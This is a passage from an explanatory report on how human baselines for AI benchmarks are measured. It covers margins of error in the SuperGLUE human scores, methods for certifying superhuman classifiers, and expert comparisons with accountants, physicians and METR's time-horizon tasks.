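BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, shows the problem most clearly. People scored 89.0% on 100 questions, and the best model later reached 92.4% on all 3,245. By the margin formula from the first section, the human score is uncertain by 6.1 points:

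1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11/100) = 0.061

The same kind of people could plausibly score from 83% to 95% on the full test, so the model's 3.4-point lead is well within the margin of error. Establishing a lead of that size would have taken about 325 questions. The perfect human score on COPA, a test of cause and effect, is also uncertain, because a panel that was wrong 3% of the time would still get 100 random items all right about once in twenty tries.

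### The 2023 audit

By 2023, the human baseline ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, and the best models beat it on six of the ten tasks. The review by Declerck and colleagues concluded that claims of superhuman performance were not adequately grounded, though some of its objections are stronger than others.

People labelled the full test set for only three of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, and for BoolQ they labelled 3% of it. Wang and colleagues chose these items at random, so testing people and models on different items makes the human scores less certain but does not bias them.

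The mixture of scoring rules is a more serious problem because it lowers some of the human scores. Most of these scores come from a majority vote, but the 80% baseline for WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is an average of individual scores. For ReCoRD, a test of filling in a missing name in a news story, *ReCoRD* (2018) describes collecting one extra worker's answer per question. The overall 89.8 therefore averages majority-vote scores with individual scores. Even so, people were ahead of the best model's 77.7% on WiC.

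Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD to $23.75 an hour for the tasks that Wang and colleagues ran themselves. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay could explain part of the models' lead on ReCoRD, where the best model scored 96.4% and people scored 91.7%. That is plausible, but nobody repeated the task at a higher wage, and the single-worker scoring could also account for the gap.

The review's evidence of faulty answer keys is harder to dismiss. In MultiRC, readers mark each proposed answer as true or false. According to one passage, the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt died at 81, but the key accepts "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" and rejects "81". People scored 81.8% on this task and the best model 89.6%. Declerck and colleagues looked for errors in tasks with suspiciously low human scores, so their examples don't show how common errors are. For BoolQ, annotators in *Do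 Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) judged 13% of the questions they re-examined to be unanswerable. One was whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but its passage never mentions Australia. Someone who guessed yes or no at random on 13% of the questions and answered the rest correctly would score 93.5% on average, about a point above the best model.

Declerck and colleagues also ran a small test at a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022. They gave 25 participants six items from WiC, and the majority agreed with the answer key on three. Eighteen of the 25 thought that "picture" meant the same in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself", but the key marks the meanings as different. The three items where the majority and the key disagreed are also on the paper's list of problematic examples, so the sample was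 not random and cannot be used to estimate how much of WiC is faulty. The test does show that the majority of a group with a professional interest in language can disagree with a dictionary's fine distinctions when they don't have those distinctions in front of them.

The review acknowledges it does not show that people are better than the models. Showing this would require a new comparison under fair conditions, which the review leaves to future work.

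### A way to certify a superhuman model

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) argues that a model can be shown to beat people even if nobody knows the correct answers. The method finds an upper bound on the human annotators' accuracy and a lower bound on the model's accuracy, then checks whether the model's lower bound is above the humans' upper bound.

The ceiling comes from how often annotators agree. Two annotators always agree when both are right, and sometimes also when both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is at least the chance that both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that when one annotator is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. This is reasonable, because easy items are easy for most people. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs gives:

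average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, two annotators gave the same label about 77% of the time. If all the annotators are equally accurate, each was right on at most about 88% of items, since the square root of 0.77 is 0.88. Without this assumption, the calculation also has to include each annotator's 100% agreement with themselves, which raises the limit on average accuracy to 90.4% for SNLI's five annotators.

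The lower bound on the model's true accuracy is its ordinary benchmark score, which measures agreement with the majority label. The score equals the accuracy on items where the majority label is correct. Where the label is wrong, Xu and colleagues assume that the model gives the correct answer more often than it repeats the majority's error, so the score understates its accuracy on those items.

They applied the method to SNLI and to SST-2, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The confidence in the last column is a guaranteed minimum, given the two assumptions and the approximate ceiling.

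| Test | Approximate human ceiling | Guaranteed human ceiling | Model | Model's floor | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.9% | 96.0% | BERT | 94.9% | None |
| SST-2 | 93.9% | 96.0% | StructBERT | 97.1% | 0.62 |
| SNLI | 87.9% | 90.4% | OpenAI's GPT (2018) | 89.9% | 0.93 |
| SNLI | 87.9% | 90.4% | SemBERT | 91.9% | 0.9999 |

On a five-category version of the film-review task, no model came near the ceiling. The strongest result, for SemBERT, depends on the approximate ceiling. With the guaranteed ceiling, the same formula gives SemBERT a confidence of about 0.7 and StructBERT no confidence. The other two models fall below that ceiling.

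The method avoids some of the problems that Declerck and colleagues found, because it compares people and models on the same items and does not assume the answer key is right. But it can show only that a model beats the average individual annotator. A majority vote or a trained expert could still outperform the model.

The assumption about the model's errors is the weak point because it fails when a model has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes, as in the first section's example. The model's score is then higher than its true accuracy. The risk is greatest in tasks like SNLI, where the labellers' habits leave patterns in the data.

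Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on two artificial tasks, in which ten crowdworkers picked out the most common colour or shape in a picture. Both assumptions held. However, the models were trained on computer-generated pictures, not on the workers' answers, so they could not have learned human mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of answers known to be correct and testing the assumptions on it wherever possible, but they had no such set for SST-2 or SNLI.

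## Professionals working under time limits

Once models had passed the crowdworker baselines, researchers turned to tasks that few crowdworkers can do, such as closing a company's monthly accounts or diagnosing a rare disease. To get a human baseline for these tasks, they had to pay accountants, doctors, programmers and scientists.

Such tasks also take much longer. The SQuAD workers had about 24 seconds per question and Karpathy spent about a minute on each ImageNet image, but one attempt at a professional task can take an afternoon or a week. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. The samples are therefore small. The accounting, research and medical baselines below come from 12, 24 and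 21 people respectively.

When only a few professionals are tested, it matters a great deal whether the baseline is their average score or the highest one. Researchers also have to set a time limit and decide which tools to allow, since professionals normally look things up.

### The average accountant and the best one

In October 2026 Mercor, a company that recruits experts and sells data for AI development, published a comparison of accountants and AI models on tasks it had designed. Mercor has a commercial interest in the result, because a finding that models have mastered today's tasks could help it sell harder ones.

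*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study in which Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants and gave them simplified versions of four tasks from its own accounting benchmark. In each task, they had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Barton calls the accountants junior, although they had about five and a half years of experience on average. They scored about 37% on average, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under 10 minutes.

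| Accountant baseline | Score | When models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 accountants | About 37% | OpenAI's o3, spring 2025 |
| Task authors' guess for a mid-level accountant | 55% | GPT-5 (about 69%) or earlier |
| Highest human score | About 90% | After GPT-5; Opus 5 or earlier |

Barton does not name the first model to pass the highest human score. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and fell well short of it, so a model first passed it sometime between then and October 2026. Using the highest score instead of the average as the baseline therefore makes the date later by at least a few months and perhaps by more than a year. The 90% may be someone's score on a single task. If so, the best accountant's average over all four tasks was probably lower, and a model could have passed it sooner.

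The average is uncertain too. Suppose the 12 accountants' individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% margin on their mean would be

1.96 × 20/√12 = 11 points

so similar accountants might average anywhere from 26% to 48%. That is enough to put o3's crossing in doubt, but not GPT-5's. Hiring more accountants would narrow this margin, but it would not make four tasks any more representative of accounting.

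The scoring also made the gap between people and models wider than their difference in skill might suggest. Mercor originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, and they came to include hidden requirements that build on one another, so overlooking one number can make much of the table wrong. If a figure depends on ten such requirements, someone who catches each one 90% of the time gets the figure right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a model that catches each one 99% of the time gets it right 90% of the time. The task writers expected junior accountants to score only 30%, so the low average did not surprise them. Barton acknowledges that the accountants had no colleagues to ask and no background knowledge of the company, and that the tasks left out parts of the job such as talking to clients.

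*TasteVal*, the test of experimental judgement from the first section, sets a higher human baseline by paying its 24 researchers to study the field first and by using the best attempt on each task. With eight tasks, each baseline is the best of about three attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three people scores on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 12, as in Mercor's study, scores 1.63 above it.

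*TasteVal* favors the human experts, because it compares their best attempt with each model's average over six runs per task. It mainly measures the computing time needed to reach a given score. Each run may use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor and 120 hours in total. If a model needs 20 processor hours to reach a score that takes the expert all 40, its multiplier is 2.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, so it beat even this demanding baseline. The evidence is weaker for Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model. Its multiplier was 1.68, but its range of 0.76 to 3.81 includes values below 1, which would mean the expert did better. These ranges come from resampling the tasks and runs, so they probably don't account for chance differences in which experts signed up.

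Multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, so doubling the baseline would delay the crossing by only about three months. The models' final scores relative to the expert's, regardless of how quickly the models reached them, doubled every 14.6 months, so on that measure the delay would be more than a year.

### What the physicians could look up

Microsoft researchers have set human baselines for medical diagnosis under two different rules about tools. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. A physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then gives a final diagnosis. One language model with the full case file supplies the findings. Another compares the diagnosis with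 the published one and accepts it if any difference would leave the patient's care largely unchanged.

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians averaged 19.9% accuracy, against 80% for Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, or 85.5% in its most accurate configuration. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. The researchers set this rule because the original cases were online, so physicians might have found the answers, and because some search engines show AI-written summaries, so the test might have measured AI as well as the physicians.

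Both reasons make sense for a test of what physicians know unaided but, as the preprint acknowledges, a doctor with a baffling case would normally look things up.

The best physician scored 41%, but this is weaker evidence of skill than it seems because each physician saw only about 36 cases. If all 21 physicians had a true accuracy of 20%, the best of them would still be expected to score about 33% by chance.

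*Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) put the system at more than twice the accuracy of general physicians, where the preprint had reported four times. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives scores for physicians with and without reference materials, which explain most of the change:

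| | Physicians | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint, no outside sources | 19.9% | 80% to 85.5% |
| 2026, no reference materials | 22% | 83% |
| 2026, textbooks and internet search | 36% | 83% |
| 2026, US emergency admissions | 47% | 80% |

On the journal cases, the system led physicians without references by 61 points and physicians with references by 47. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the earlier ban on tools accounts for about a quarter of the 61-point lead. Some of that 14-point difference could come from physicians finding the published case, which the ban was meant to prevent.

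The later study also used newer models and added the emergency cases. According to a Ukrainian report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), the system performed best on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whereas the preprint's main results used o3. The emergency cases address part of an objection to the preprint, whose cases were all chosen to be difficult and instructive. The physicians did much better on the emergency cases, and the system's lead shrank to 33 points.

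In both versions, generalists worked alone on cases that hospitals would usually give to specialists or teams. MAI-DxO has one model play five roles on a panel, including a role that argues against the leading diagnosis, and its most accurate configuration in the preprint combines several panels. Nori and colleagues ask whether such systems should be compared with individual physicians or with hospital teams. The results support the claim that the system outperforms a generalist working alone, but they provide little evidence about how it compares with a team of specialists.

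### Human time as the scale

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a task and uses that time as a measure of the task's difficulty. It then has models attempt tasks of many lengths and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time. The task length at which a model succeeds on half of its attempts is called its 50% time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes skilled people four hours, though it may finish in minutes.

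METR times professional contractors with about five years' experience on average, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to another benchmark. The contractors get the same resources as the AI agents. On one group of machine learning tasks, they could also use language models. AI help makes people faster, so the tasks count as shorter, which lowers the models' time horizons.

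METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, leaving out failed ones. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 8 hours, and a third gives up after 10. The task then counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. If the third person had finished at 10 hours, the figure would have been 5.4 hours, and that person would have needed even longer. Leaving out failures therefore makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which understates the models' horizons.

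*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that counting failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The choice of people could matter more, because an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

These errors move crossing dates only a little because models are improving so fast. METR's original results showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. At that pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves a crossing date by about five months, and counting failed attempts moves it by one or two. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the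 analysis.

If stronger people took the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones, which could change the trend itself. The newest models' horizons depend most on the hard tasks, so this bias would understate recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

The longest tasks also have the weakest human baselines. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR guesses the human times for these tasks more often than for shorter ones. Cotra was discussing a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks with far longer estimated human times.

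A time horizon doesn't by itself show whether a model is better than people. It is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. The human times come only from people who succeeded, so the time horizon doesn't show how often people fail.

The November report also included tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models were weaker at these than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when an algorithm checks it.

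### Whether more time would change the ranking

In Mercor's study, Opus 5 scored 100% on every attempt, so with more time the accountants could at best have tied with it. They might well have beaten earlier models, though, and if their average score had been higher, models would have passed it later than spring 2025.

The physicians in Microsoft's preprint had no time limit, but they had a reason to hurry because the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. Physicians who spent more money on tests and visits tended to be more accurate, which suggests that a slower, more thorough approach might have helped. This is only a correlation, though, and better physicians may simply order more tests. Working more slowly seems unlikely to have closed a gap of 60 points.

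A longer limit is most likely to matter in a test like *TasteVal*, where scores have no practical ceiling. An expert whose result was still improving when the 40 processor hours ran out could, with more time, overtake a model whose result had levelled off. *TasteVal* warns that a different computing budget can change the multipliers. But an Opus 5.5 run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's attempt, so letting both sides spend the same amount of money might widen the model's lead.

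Giving people more time could make models look better on METR's scale. Some attempts that now fail would succeed slowly, which would raise the average human time for those tasks and therefore the time horizon of any model that can do them.

### What developers should report about the people

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard from the first section, was written partly because AI developers sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without defining the expertise of the people in the comparison. Developers following its checklist report details of the people and the test conditions, the human performance statistics, and how the researchers elicited that performance. A developer without a human baseline has to offer another point of comparison and explain it.

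The checklist lists uncertainty measures and the number of runs under the model's performance. A human score needs a margin of error at least as much, because hiring another 12 accountants costs more than running a model again. Reporting the average, the range and the number of people also lets readers choose a baseline other than the one in the headline.

Differences in test conditions can favour either the humans or the AI. In Microsoft's preprint, the physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the headline AI scores covered all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so using only those cases for both would have slightly widened the AI lead. Readers can work this out only because Nori and colleagues reported both sets of results. STREAM covers how a test is reported rather than how good it is, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still have a poor baseline.

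Press reports on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields, often give human experts a score of about 90%, but it is unclear whether anyone measured this. No one is an expert in all the fields, so a measured score would have to combine the results of specialists answering questions in their own subjects. It would also depend on how researchers matched specialists to questions and what the specialists were allowed to look up. Without a stated group of people and test conditions, the 90% figure is not a human baseline, and exceeding it does not show that a model beats experts.
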